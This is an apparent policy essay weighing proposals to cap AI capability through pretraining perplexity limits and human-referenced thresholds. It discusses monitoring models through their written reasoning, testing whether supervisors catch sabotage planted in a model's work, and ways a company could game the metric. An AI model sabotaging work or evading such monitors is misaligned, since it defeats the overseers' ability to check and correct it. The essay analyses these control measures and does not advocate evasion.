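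AI was already superhuman at predicting the next word in 2020, when the most advanced systems still couldn't do arithmetic reliably. Nobody does this task professionally, so the participants in the 2022 study were not experts, and people might improve with practice. But practice seems very unlikely to bring them close to a modern model. A limit that allowed AI to be only slightly better than people at predicting text would have banned nearly every chatbot ever released.

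Researchers could instead find the perplexity at which models match people at something more important, such as research or hacking, and base the limit on that. This would work only if models with the same perplexity always had about the same abilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a counterexample in GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

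In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to cross a limit until our ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the tools that monitor models by reading their written reasoning. This proposal treats people as supervisors of AI rather than as a benchmark for it. I think this is a much better idea than counting points above human level, because control depends on whether people can tell what a model is doing.

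Researchers could test whether supervisors can catch sabotage by planting known examples in a model's work and counting how often the people responsible find them with their usual tools. Supervisors don't have to be able to do the work themselves. Mathematicians can confirm an AI's proof with a proof checker even if none of them could have found it. But in fields with no such checker, a supervisor who can't do the task may also be unable to recognise a bad result.

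Loosening the limit as human abilities grow could cause problems if those abilities include the use of AI. Suppose a rule allows AI to score up to 50% higher than people using the best available tools. If people score 100 with today's models, developers may build one that scores 150. With its help, people reach 160, so the limit rises to 240. AI never exceeds the limit, but people's scores depend more and more on the system they are trying to limit. The rule would have to specify whether "human ability" means what people can do without AI, and OpenAI's 2021 and 2024 baselines show one way to settle this.

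### Can a company stay under the limit and still build a more capable model?

Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each assign the next word a probability of 1/16. The perplexity on that word is 16 for a model that treats it as one token, but 4 for a model that splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, although the two predictions are equally good. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove this difference.

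Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a company that trains a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any word containing that letter, so a single "zebra" in the test would make its perplexity infinite. That is the worst possible score, so the model would fall within any limit, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but a company could find subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method is a trick or a real improvement.

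We also don't know how low perplexity can go. No predictor can have a perplexity below 2 on a record of fair coin tosses, because each toss is unpredictable. Ordinary text is also partly unpredictable, but nobody knows how much, so we can't tell how close a model is to the minimum. Pachocki acknowledges this problem.

The most important reply came from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. On 4 December, he published Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offered to work on shared measures. He regards loss as an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, its initial training. But loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, when companies teach it to solve scientific problems, write code and behave well by having it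 practise tasks and rewarding success.

Kaplan therefore argues that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. As Lorica notes, this training has its own alignment problems, so the limit might encourage companies to make their models more capable in a riskier way. Companies could also use the wait to invent better training methods.

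Ivanov estimates this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best models overall (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). If the leading models gained 20 points a year on some scale, they would still gain about 10 at a fixed perplexity. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' private models. Progress under a real limit could be faster than the estimate, because companies would move money and researchers from pretraining to everything else.

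Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that reinforcement learning and similar methods could already turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a company could respect the perplexity limit and still cross OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. They support the proposal anyway, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think a slower pace and an imperfect standard would be better than neither, and companies could add other limits later. They would favour the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted stockpiling unused training methods. Without that restriction, a company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could catch up very quickly.

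I agree that the limit would be worth having as one safeguard among several. Halving the speed would give researchers twice as long to run trials and improve monitoring. But the limit would apply to only one ingredient of capability, so telling the public that it keeps AI within some distance of human ability would be misleading.

### What happens when no person can pass?

Thresholds that mention people depend on finding people who can do the task, at least some of the time. As AI improves, that will become harder:

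| Threshold | What someone has to measure | What happens if no person can do the task |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed task, such as finding unknown flaws without help | Whether the model succeeds | Still works, as long as somebody can check the result |
| Uplift to a novice or expert | Success rates with and without the model | Works only if some people succeed with the model's help |
| Replacing a worker | How the model's work compares with a particular employee's | There is no employee to compare it with |
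| A set distance above people | Human and AI ability on the same scale | The distance has no clear meaning |

The last row is especially hard to apply to ordinary test scores. If people score 60% on a test, no machine can be twice as good, because the maximum is 100%. If people score zero, any machine that gets one question right is infinitely better. Whether a company can cross a limit of "twice human ability" could therefore depend only on how hard the test is.

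Fixed tasks avoid this arithmetic, but somebody has to choose them in advance, and a model may be dangerous in a way that nobody listed. A company can also set the threshold too high, so that the warning comes after the harm, or too low, so that every new model triggers it and people stop taking it seriously. Human comparisons still help in choosing the tasks. A machine that can do what thousands of people can already do adds little danger unless it makes the task much cheaper or faster, so a task that only a few dozen specialists can do is a better candidate.

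For weapons, the most useful measurement is what novices can do with a model's help, and a company shouldn't wait for the model to match an expert before acting. For cyberattacks that run without a person, the most useful measurement is whether the attack works. For AI research, the speed of progress is better evidence than comparing the model to a junior researcher or a mid-career engineer, provided that the company acts on the first month of acceleration.
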